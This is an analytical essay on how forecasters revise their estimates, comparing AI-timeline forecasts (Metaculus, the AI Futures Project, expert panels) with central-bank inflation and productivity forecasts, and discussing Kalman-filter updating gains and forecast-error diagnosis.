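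The panel's answers also don't fit together well. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours in December 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. The median expert put that milestone in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. The experts may have expected progress to slow down, or, like some inflation forecasters, they may have revised their near-term forecast without revising later ones to match. The panel's individual answers could show which explanation is right, but medians of separate questions can't.

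No revision followed directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the next wave, from 19 May to 10 June, covered risks, and the institute planned to cover benefits in the one after.

The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, apparently for the first time in this form, so it gives an estimate but no revision. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that they won't agree by then. If one person had given both medians, her overall median would be nearer 2057. The question is also about the panel's future opinion of AGI, and the institute has already corrected its launch report because of an error involving that sort of framing.

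### Forecasts for 2025 that were about right

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. The last column below shows the change they expected as a percentage of the change that happened, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower figure means they expected too little progress.

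| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected change as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
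| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

On the five benchmarks, the forecasters expected about 90% of the progress that occurred, though they overestimated progress on one. The starting values predate OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was open, so people who answered late had an easier task. The participants were also unusual, since most came through a newsletter on AI and social media, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Those with longer timelines scored about as well, which suggests that forecasting 2025 accurately did not require short timelines.

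The forecasters did worst on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7bn used OpenAI data from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was nearer $6.4bn. This is another case of the real-time data problem, but the forecast would have been wrong even with the correct figure. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4bn gives $19.2bn, which was still too low.

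They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Kokotajlo, who has very short timelines (his AGI median appears below), did worst on RE-Bench, where he predicted faster progress than occurred, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Todd reaches a harsher verdict, mainly because he scored a different group over a longer period. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most other members. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says his prediction was too low because progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often landed halfway between the old trend and the new one, a gain of about a half, which was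 defensible at the time.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters in 2025, also struggled in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January looked much too conservative a month later.

### A reversal in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have the longest public record of individual AGI forecasts with stated reasons. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both members' medians, and the April 2026 row adds the change of about a year and a half that they reported that month.

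| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their timelines for years, lengthened them during 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. If we ignore shifts of half a year or less and include a further shortening in November 2026, five of Kokotajlo's seven pairs of consecutive revisions went in the same direction, as did six of Lifland's eight. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, at least that many pairs would match 23% of the time for Kokotajlo and 14% for Lifland. The two also work together, so their records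 are not independent. There are too few data to establish that either forecaster tends to keep revising in the same direction.

Kokotajlo's prediction of his own next revision is better evidence than the correlations. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 30 December, he kept his median unchanged but said that some private information pointed to shorter timelines and that he expected his next update to go that way. An FOMC member would rarely put such an expectation in writing. His next update, three months later, did go that way. By Nordhaus's standard, he should have made part of that revision in December. His position was not quite inconsistent, since a median can be likely to fall a little and have a small chance of rising a lot.

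#### Why the 2025 forecasts moved later

Most of the 2025 lengthening came from a new model. The group compared its old and new models for a *superhuman coder*, an AI that matches a company's best programmers and works far faster. With median settings the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group broke the five years down as follows:

- About two years came from giving less credit to AI systems that speed up AI research before they can fully automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research, and a bug had inflated the speed-up.
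- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, where the old model had counted only labour.
- The last year came from new parameter estimates, of which 0.6 years reflected slower growth than expected in the 80% time horizon.

So perhaps an eighth of the change was a direct response to a forecast that had proved wrong. The group itself wrote that modelling improvements had moved its views more than new evidence had. A reader who saw only the dates would have concluded that AI was falling short of expectations. Several newspapers reported roughly that, and also confused the most likely year with the median.

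The forecasters added their own judgement to the model's results. Lifland's settings gave late 2030 for the arrival of an *automated coder*, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. He moved this to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. By April 2026 his forecast was mid-2030, slightly earlier than the model's original date. Kokotajlo's intuition was that coding automation was less than five years away, but he mostly overrode it in favour of the model. On the evidence since, both would have done better to leave out the adjustments or make them in the other direction.

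Other people, including Metaculus users and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, lengthened their timelines in 2025 without using this model, so it can't be the whole explanation. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained that he had considered unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible and had not seen it. His update was sound. If a fast year was one way to reach AGI early, then not seeing one should lower the probability of an early date, even if that date later turns out to be right.

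#### Why they moved back

The April 2026 revision depended far more on evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland added three newly tested models, switched to METR's updated measurements and cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

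A simple exponential gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Going from 1.5 hours to three working years of 2,000 hours each takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old doubling time of 5.5 months. At four months per doubling it takes 48 months, and lowering the target to one working year saves another six. The group's model is more complicated, but most of the change came from a shorter measured doubling time, and a smaller part came from a judgement about what the target should be.

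Greenblatt also reversed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times longer. He had the trend roughly right but had misjudged how much the time horizon depended on the kind of task.

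In August the group rebuilt its model again, and this time the dates hardly changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from company revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave about the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. The group also began forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, so the revisions before and after August are not strictly comparable.

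The largest surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that would let a company replace all its human researchers, in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

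They did not have time to rebuild the model, so they kept it and discarded every simulated future that did not match the new estimate. The median for a superhuman researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. That date comes from a small subset of simulations from a model that had just failed, so it deserves less trust than its precision suggests. The group also gave weight to the simpler extrapolations in the same post, which ran from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

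Later evidence moved the forecasts further in the same direction as the April revision, which suggests that the revision was too small. If it had been a reaction to noise, later evidence should have tended to reverse it. For 2025, a change of model explains most of the AI Futures Project's move, and reasonable updating on an unremarkable year explains Greenblatt's. Reaction to noise fits Metaculus best, since its users reversed most of a three-year move within nine months, but they were reading the same news as the other forecasters and may have had the same good reasons.

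### Central bank patterns in the AI record

Both AI forecasters and central bankers have made long runs of revisions in one direction. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines through 2024, and FOMC members lowered their estimate of the longer-run interest rate through most of the 2010s. The AI forecasters' runs ended sooner. Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project each reversed direction twice in about 18 months, while the FOMC, which rounds its median estimate to quarter points, can leave it unchanged for longer than that.

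AI forecasters also depend on their models, but in a different way. The Bank of England kept COMPASS, and with it the fixed 2%, through many forecast rounds. The AI Futures Project replaced or substantially rebuilt its model in December 2025 and again in August 2026. This protects it from the Bank's problem, but a model that lasts eight months rarely has time to produce the repeated misses that Bernanke treats as a warning.

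AI forecasters have nothing like the FOMC's 2% goal. The closest equivalent is the tendency in the AI Impacts surveys to place hard problems about the same number of years away each time. This is harder to spot than a fixed 2% because the published date moves. A forecaster who gives 2028, then 2031, then 2034 seems to be responding to bad news, but may only be repeating the same number of years in answers given three years apart.

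## Telling justified caution from excessive inertia

A forecaster who moves only halfway to a new trend may be making a mistake or responding sensibly to noisy figures. Either way, the forecaster revises in several steps, as FOMC members did with their estimates of the longer-run interest rate and Kokotajlo and Lifland did with their AGI dates. To tell which it is, we need to know roughly how much of a typical surprise comes from a change in the trend rather than from noise. Economists have studied this closely for US productivity, or output per hour of work, whose trend growth fell in the 1970s and rose again in the 1990s.

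### A rule for partial updating

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, compared forecasters' estimates of that trend with a simple updating rule. They treated each year's growth as a trend plus noise, and let the trend drift:

growth = trend + noise

trend = last year's trend + drift

Noise and drift are independent random amounts that average zero. The forecaster sees growth but never the trend. Under these assumptions the best estimate, known as the Kalman filter, is

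new estimate = old estimate + G × (observed growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and G is the gain. Its best value depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio r, the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise:

G = (r/2) × (√(1 + 4/r) − 1)

If the trend hardly ever drifts, r is close to zero, and so is the gain. If r is very large, the gain approaches 1 and the forecaster should accept each new figure almost in full. A gain below 1 can be right here because the surprise is the raw gap between the latest figure and the estimate, and most of that gap may be noise. In the regressions on inflation forecasts, a gain below 1 was a fault because it measured how much of a justified move the forecaster made.

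For annual US productivity growth, Edge and colleagues used a gain of 0.115. It comes from another study's estimate of 0.03 per quarter, and it implies r of about 0.015, so the yearly drift is typically about an eighth as large as the noise. They also tried a lower and a higher value. After a permanent change in the trend, each gain closes the gap at its own speed:

| Annual gain | Years to close half the gap | Share of the gap left after ten years |
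|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 | 43% |
| 0.115 | 5.7 | 29% |
| 0.22 | 2.8 | 8% |

### Forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s

The researchers then collected published estimates of trend productivity growth and ran the rule on the official data as they stood each January. The best source for the 1970s is the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president. The table shows the years in which it gave an estimate.

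| January or February of | CEA estimate | Rule with a gain of 0.115 |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 1971 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 1974 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 1977 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1978 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 1979 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Over the decade the council's estimate fell by 1.3 points and the rule's by 1.2. The two didn't always move together. The council first cut its estimate in 1974, when the rule still gave a slightly higher figure than in 1970.

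There are three sets of forecasts for the 1990s. One is from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress, and the third column is the average from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| January or February of | CBO | CEA | Professional forecasters | Rule with a gain of 0.115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
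| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Economists now date the acceleration to the mid-1990s, so the forecasters and the rule both look about four years late. The rule also matched the professional forecasters' dip in 1997, their jump in 2000 and their retreat after the 2001 recession. The CBO moved further than the rule between 1997 and 2001, by 1.5 points against 1.2. The researchers didn't tune the gain to get this match, since it came from a study using GDP data that ended in 1995. A gain of 0.22 gave estimates that jumped around more than the published ones.

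Much of the delay came from the data. The official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7% in January 1997 and 2.7% by January 2000. When Edge and colleagues ran the same rule on the data available in 2004, its estimate for early 1997 was 1.7% instead of 1.0%. Some Federal Reserve officials suspected at the time that the figures were missing an acceleration, but a forecaster who trusted the figures had no reason to raise her estimate. Part of the jump in 2000 came from a new way of measuring GDP, which added 0.4 points to annual growth for 1987 to 1994 and 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998.

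A forecaster who followed the rule exactly would still have revised repeatedly in the same direction after each change in the trend. This is consistent with Nordhaus's test, because her revisions are uncorrelated on average over all surprises, including the many that later reverse. They follow this pattern only after a true change, and anyone who picks out the 1970s or the 1990s in hindsight is choosing periods when the trend did change.

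### If the trend jumps

The match shows that forecasters behaved as if their gain was about 0.1, but not that 0.1 was the right gain. Estimates of the gain are very uncertain. One that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90% interval that includes zero, even though it draws on decades of data. They also say that shifts in trend appear to be infrequent, whereas their rule is the best one for a trend that drifts a little every year. They defend the rule as an approximation.

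When a trend moves in jumps, the forecaster needs a gain that changes over time. Between jumps, she should ignore nearly all surprises. After a jump, she should discard the old data and average only the new figures, which means a gain of 1 in the first year, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on.

How much this matters depends on the noise. Suppose the trend falls by one point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. This is close to the US case, where the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s were about as large as the standard deviation of productivity growth. Four years later, someone who knew the date of the jump and averaged the new figures would typically be wrong by 0.5 points. Someone who had the trend right beforehand and kept using a gain of 0.115 would be wrong by about 0.64, so knowing the date helps surprisingly little. Assuming a jump that never happened is the worse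 mistake, because the typical error is still 0.5 points, while keeping the gain at 0.115 would give an error of about 0.2.

With half as much noise, the forecaster who knows the date is now wrong by 0.25 points after four years, while the one who keeps the gain at 0.115 is still wrong by 0.62. The case for caution is therefore good for US productivity but much weaker for any series in which a change stands out clearly from the noise.

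A forecaster who estimates the gain from a calm period will get it too low. If the drift over those years was only a twentieth as large as the noise, the formula gives a gain of 0.05, and at that rate, closing half of the gap takes 14 years. Her estimate would be reasonable given what she had seen, but wrong once the calm ended. The data behind Edge and colleagues' gain included the 1970s slowdown, but the CEA in 1970 had no such episode in its recent data.

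Some evidence favours an abrupt fall in US trend growth in the 1970s. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, fits a model of the US economy in which trend growth changes once, and households and firms can change their beliefs about it at a different date. In the fitted model, trend growth halved, most likely in the early 1970s, but households and firms behaved as if they accepted this only in the early to mid 2000s.

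The updating rule can't justify a thirty-year delay. With a gain of 0.115, less than 3% of the gap would remain after thirty years, and the CEA had already closed the gap by 1979. However, the long delay may come from allowing only one break in the trend. As *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* acknowledges, the trend could have risen in the 1990s, and the change in beliefs in the 2000s could reflect a second fall. In that case, people may have recognised each change fairly quickly.

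A forecaster can check the gain without knowing the true trend. If the gain is right, one surprise should not help predict the next. If it is too low, the estimate lags behind the trend and the surprises keep falling on the same side. Two or three misses in a row on one side are common by chance, but a longer run suggests that the forecaster should raise the gain, or use a formal test for a break in the trend to decide whether to start the estimate again.

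### Corrections and later years

Data corrections are a good reason to react less to the first published figure. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, studied 408 versions of the US data on output per hour, published between 1968 and 2023. They found that changes made more than five years after the first release are at least about 60% as large as the ordinary variation in growth. Their model combines several releases of each year's figure, and for output per hour it gives more than half the weight to the periodic overhauls of the statistics and the latest corrections. A forecaster may wait years for either. Edge and colleagues took their gains from studies that used corrected data, and they expect the best gain for newly published figures to be lower still.

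Economists learn what a year's productivity trend was mostly from the years that follow, rather than from corrections to that year's data. Goto and colleagues measured the uncertainty about a year's trend before any data for that year exist, and how much of it each kind of information removes. All releases of that year's figure, including every correction, reduce the uncertainty to 67% of its initial level. Twelve further years of growth figures reduce it to 26%. For a broader measure of productivity, which also accounts for capital, the figures are 78% and 36%. This is why estimates made at the time lag behind turning points such as the one around 2001.

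Sometimes the estimate changes when the data do not. The CBO first put trend growth in the broader measure at 1.2% for 2010, later cut it to 0.6%, and raised it to 3.0% in 2021. The official figure for actual growth in 2010 stayed near 3.0% throughout, so the CBO had changed its view of how much of that growth was trend.

None of this justifies ignoring a correction once it arrives. The CBO and the professional forecasters raised their estimates sharply in early 2000, within months of the overhaul of the US national accounts. The uncertainty is also a reason to give a wide range around the forecast, but forecasters can do that and still revise their central estimate every year.

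### The UK's halfway assumption

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body that has made the government's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010, has a less defensible record. UK productivity grew by 2.1% a year from 1998 to 2007, then by 0.6% from 2010 to 2019 and 0.4% from 2020 to 2024. The OBR kept forecasting a recovery. In March 2025 it acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that successive trend forecasts had been too optimistic.

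The OBR cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points in November 2017, and made several other large reductions to the path of trend productivity. But Christensen and Thwaites (2025) pointed out in *Trend setters*, a briefing for the Resolution Foundation think tank, that the growth assumption had changed little in the eight years since. By March 2025 the OBR expected growth to settle at about 1.3%, roughly halfway between the averages for the decades before and after the 2008 financial crisis.

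That halfway point is hard to justify under either view of the trend. If the trend dropped abruptly in 2008, the best estimate is close to the average since then, about 0.5%. If it drifts, the weight on the years before the crisis should have shrunk a little every year. By the end of 2024, those years would have had a weight of 16% with a gain of 0.115 or 29% with a gain of 0.08, whereas the OBR's rule gave them nearly half.

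We can roughly calculate what the updating rule would have produced from the averages above, starting at 2.1% and leaving out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009:

| End of | Gain of 0.08 | Gain of 0.115 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Even with the slowest of the three gains that Edge and colleagues used, the estimate would have been about 1.0% by the end of 2024. The OBR adopted 1.0% in November 2025, in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). But the calculation uses today's figures, and the OBR says earlier versions of the data showed growth after the pandemic rising towards its old assumption. The UK may also have a different signal-to-noise ratio from the US. The OBR also had reason to expect a rebound, since productivity had recovered quickly after earlier shocks. Its new forecast still includes a modest recovery, partly because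 it expects AI to add 0.2 points to annual growth within five years.

Assuming a rebound for fifteen years is risky because a forecaster can always postpone it. In 2017, someone who gave the old trend a 50% chance of returning could have defended a halfway forecast, but each weak year after that should have lowered that probability.

The timing of the downgrade also suggests inertia, since a forecaster who cuts her estimate after good news is using evidence she already had. Christensen and Thwaites called the downgrade overdue because of the long record, and noted that the latest news was, if anything, good. Official figures showed productivity falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025, but the survey behind the hours data was faulty. Christensen and Thwaites estimated, largely from tax records, that productivity grew by 1.6%.

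*Navigating in the fog*, from another think tank, IPPR, argued against the cut. It said that the latest productivity figures gave no immediate reason to change the forecast, because statisticians often revise them heavily, and that the Bank of England had recently become slightly more optimistic. That is a good argument against reacting to one bad quarter, but it doesn't address a decade and a half of forecast misses.

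Christensen and Thwaites think forecasters are right to revise trend estimates rarely, because a single year's figure is so unreliable. But when the gain is low, the updating rule calls for a small revision every year, and eight years of small revisions add up. Their proposal that the OBR review the assumption annually would fit the rule better than their defence of rare revisions.

### Choosing a gain for AI

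The same rule works for any AI measure that forecasters track at regular intervals. Take a time horizon that has been doubling every six months, which is 0.5 doublings per quarter. Suppose the variance of the drift in that pace is half the variance of the noise, so r = 0.5. The formula gives

G = 0.25 × (√9 − 1) = 0.5

and the forecaster closes half of any gap in one period. Now suppose progress speeds up permanently to a doubling every four months, or 0.75 doublings per quarter, and leave out the noise to keep the arithmetic simple. The table compares her estimates with those of someone who uses 0.115 per quarter.

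| Quarters after the change | Estimated doubling time, gain of 0.5 | Estimated doubling time, gain of 0.115 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1 | 4.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 2 | 4.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 4 | 4.1 months | 5.0 months |

A forecaster with a high gain overreacts when the surprise is a fluke. Going from a two-hour horizon to a working month takes 38 months at the old pace. After one fast quarter, the forecaster with a gain of 0.5 would bring the date forward by almost eight months, and the one with a gain of 0.115 by two months. If growth then returned to normal, the forecaster with the higher gain would have to reverse nearly all of that revision, as Metaculus users may have had to do in 2025 and 2026.

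Whether Todd's gain of about a half was too cautious depends on how much the underlying pace of AI progress varies relative to the noise in the data, and nobody has established that ratio. For US productivity growth, the ratio is only about 0.001 on quarterly data, so a gain of 0.5 per quarter assumes that the pace of AI progress is far less stable, relative to the noise, than productivity growth.

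To choose the ratio, a forecaster would need to know how far two measurements of the same model can differ. In the example, the first surprise is a quarter of a doubling, so the measured horizon is 19% longer than she expected. If changing the tasks or the prompts often changes the result by more than that, she can learn very little from this surprise. She could estimate this noise by repeating the test on the same model and by comparing each model's first published figure with later corrections.

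Errors of this kind also behave differently from the noise in Edge and colleagues' equations, where an unusually good year permanently raises the level of productivity but doesn't affect growth the next year. If an evaluator overstates one model's time horizon, measured growth is too high in that quarter and too low in the next, when a more accurate figure replaces it. A forecaster should therefore respond less to a single leap. If the next figure shows ordinary growth from the new level, the leap was probably real.

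Model release dates add more noise. The best public model may stay the same for months and then improve a great deal in a week, even though research inside the company continued steadily. Measuring over half a year instead of a month smooths out some of this, but the forecaster then waits longer for each new figure. She must also calculate the gain for the interval she uses, since a gain of 0.5 per quarter closes 94% of a gap within a year.

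The drift in the trend is the hardest part to measure, because estimating it requires a history in which the pace has changed several times, and METR's series is short. If the pace looks steady over most of the series, the formula will give a gain close to zero, which repeats the calm-period mistake. Forecasters will therefore have to choose the ratio partly by judgement, but they can at least report how much the date moves under a low gain and a high one.

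## Finding the step in the forecasting process that delays revision

A forecaster who gives news the right weight can still revise late if her institution takes in news slowly. At a central bank, a surprise has to pass through a model, a round of manual adjustments and a committee before it changes the published forecast, and each of these can hold some of it back. One way to find the slow step is to rerun an old forecast with the true values of everything it took as given, such as energy prices. If the error mostly disappears, outside events caused it, and if it remains, the cause is the model or the people adjusting it.

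Bernanke proposed this kind of diagnosis in the fifth recommendation of his review. He wanted the Bank of England's staff to trace large forecast errors to their sources, especially errors that the Bank's standard assumptions about energy prices, interest rates and government spending don't explain. Staff and committee members would then meet regularly to consider changing an assumption or a model instead of making another small adjustment to the last forecast.

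### Where a forecast round can miss a break

Each round starts from the previous forecast, as the committee has instructed, and the latest data determine only the first two or three quarters of the new one. A surprise in the data therefore changes those quarters almost at once, but later quarters change only if the model carries the surprise forward or someone decides to change them. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the typical error for 2022 to 2025 at 0.2 percentage points for annual inflation in the current quarter and 4.9 points for inflation two years ahead. Some of that gap is inevitable, because statisticians have already published most of the data behind the current figure.

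Bernanke accepts that this incrementalism is usually sensible. But Stockton warned the Bank about it in a 2012 review, nine years before inflation rose sharply, so knowing about the habit was not enough to end it.

COMPASS, which fixes long-run inflation expectations at 2%, also tends to return the economy to normal too quickly. If workers respond to a price shock by asking for raises that cover last year's price increases, wage growth stays high and inflation falls more slowly than in the model.

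The staff knew about this weakness and relied increasingly on other models. But producing the current forecast left them little time to re-estimate or test the models. Staff who answered Bernanke's survey had been in their current role for about three years on average, so few can have done the same job through an earlier change of regime.

Judgemental adjustments can make up for a model's faults, but they can also hide them. Suppose the model puts inflation two years ahead at 2.0% in every round, and the committee adds 0.4 points, then another 0.3, then another 0.3. Each change looks modest, but together they put the committee's forecast a full point above the model's. Bernanke says a continuing need for such adjustments may be a symptom of a problem with the model, or with how the staff and committee see the economy. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, supports keeping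 detailed records of each adjustment and the reasons for it, so that forecasters can later work out how much each one contributed to an error. The Bank's staff kept records, but their outdated software made that kind of analysis difficult.

In the last step, the committee agrees on the forecast. Members vote individually on interest rates and often dissent in public, but they had no formal way to dissent from the forecast. Stockton had proposed a vote on it, but the Bank did not adopt the idea. A member who expected high inflation to last could try to persuade the others or give a speech. The Bank has since replaced its "best collective judgement" with a projection that a majority of members consider a reasonable baseline.

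Bernanke suggests using forecast errors to test whether such a committee suffers from groupthink. If the errors come mainly from unpredictable events such as a jump in gas prices, groupthink is probably not the problem. If they come from repeated failures to correct a model or a judgement, the committee may need to hear more from people who disagree with it.

### The evidence against blaming the process

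Other central banks, with different models and committees, made errors of about the same size. Bernanke compared them using the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones. The table shows this error in percentage points for inflation forecasts made one year ahead. The last row is the average of private forecasts for the UK.

| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
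|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Private forecasters, UK inflation | 0.62 | 4.67 |

The Bank of England's errors had a 0.97 correlation with those of the private forecasters, but this doesn't prove everyone's process was sound. Forecasters who read the same research and hold the same beliefs about inflation can all be slow to revise, and Bernanke notes that central banks in general may share any flaws in method.

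Simple statistical models offer a better test because they involve no committee and no pressure to defend a previous forecast. For its 2026 evaluation, the Bank of England rebuilt the forecasts that several models would have made in each quarter since 2015, using only the data available at the time. None did better than the Bank overall. For 2022 to 2025, the simplest model, which predicts inflation from its own recent values, made two-year forecasts that were too low by 3.9 percentage points on average, the same as the Bank's. Its one-year forecasts were too low by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the Bank's. In Coroneo's independent tests, the Bank also beat common statistical benchmarks on inflation and roughly matched professional forecasters.

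Like COMPASS, a model that predicts inflation from its past values has an anchor. Its forecasts return towards inflation's historical average, which in the UK had been close to 2% since the late 1990s. The model's failure therefore shows only that forecasting without the committee would not have helped.

Two details in the evaluation are less favourable to the Bank. The simple model forecast unemployment better than the Bank did up to a year ahead, partly because the government kept extending its pandemic furlough scheme after the Bank had assumed it would end. And COMPASS, run without human judgement, would have made inflation errors about a tenth smaller than the Bank's at two and three years ahead, which staff regard as a minor difference. That run used a version of COMPASS that the Bank adopted only in February 2025, with a better treatment of energy. Forecasters in those years were probably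 using judgement partly to make up for faults in the model that staff have since fixed.

Energy prices explain much of the largest miss. In August 2021 the Bank forecast inflation of about 2.6% for the last quarter of 2022, and the outcome was 10.8%, an error of 8.2 points. Wholesale gas prices had risen by more than 600%. When the staff put the actual energy prices into the old forecast, those prices explained about 4 points of the error. Other countries' export prices also rose more than expected, which explained almost 1 more point under the Bank's usual assumptions about how those prices affect prices in British shops.

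Bank staff attribute a further 2 points to those export prices feeding through faster and more completely than usual. That part isn't purely a shock, because even with perfect knowledge of export prices, the forecasters would have needed a different model to predict it. The energy estimate has a similar weakness, since the staff calculated it with the improved 2025 model, not the one they used in 2021. Even so, no reasonable process would have prevented most of the error, because nobody in August 2021 was forecasting a sevenfold rise in gas prices.

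### What the shocks leave unexplained

After the peak, inflation fell more slowly than the Bank expected. Its two-year forecasts since August 2021 have been too low on average, by nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Bank staff again replaced the assumptions with the actual values, this time using the models that had produced each forecast, but the change explained little of the inflation error. Energy prices fell faster than the forecasts made from late 2021 to mid-2022 had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast.

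Under Bernanke's test, this pattern would count against the process. The evidence is limited to nine overlapping two-year forecasts from a single inflation surge, but the remaining errors point to the link between prices and wages. Higher inflation raised people's inflation expectations and therefore their wage demands, which raised prices again. The staff estimate that this loop was adding nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. In a separate study of forecasts from 2011 to 2024, Bank researchers found signs that the forecasters had underestimated how strongly wage growth feeds into inflation two to three years later, though the result depends heavily on which years are included.

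It is still unclear whether this was a structural break. The staff think workers may have become less willing to accept falling real wages, or firms may now raise prices more for a given rise in wages. If so, the old relationships won't return when the shocks fade. Otherwise, the loop was a large but temporary effect that nobody could have measured from earlier, smaller shocks.

The committee dealt with this before the modellers had rebuilt the model. In August 2023 it said it expected these effects to take longer to fade than they had taken to build up, and it added them to the forecast by hand. The adjustments reduced the errors on average, so a rule banning them would probably have made the forecasts worse. But they came about two years after inflation had begun to exceed the forecasts.

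The Bank's inflation forecasts also narrowly passed Nordhaus's test, which checks whether earlier revisions predict later ones, while its unemployment and GDP forecasts failed it. An institution can therefore pass a general efficiency test and still miss a change in one important relationship.

### Forecasts that assume the policy will work

A central bank chooses its interest rate to bring inflation back to target, usually within about two years. If it forecast that inflation would still be too high by then, it would have reason to raise the rate further. Goodhart and Pradhan (2023), in *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting*, tested how closely this ties the forecast to the target. The Bank of England's two-year forecasts averaged 2.01% from 1997 to 2008 and 2.00% from 2011 to 2019, on the present measure of inflation. The Fed's forecasts became almost as rigid.

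A constant forecast can look accurate on average. When Goodhart and Pradhan regressed outcomes on the Bank's forecasts for the first of those periods, the coefficient was 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, but the forecasts explained none of the variation in inflation.

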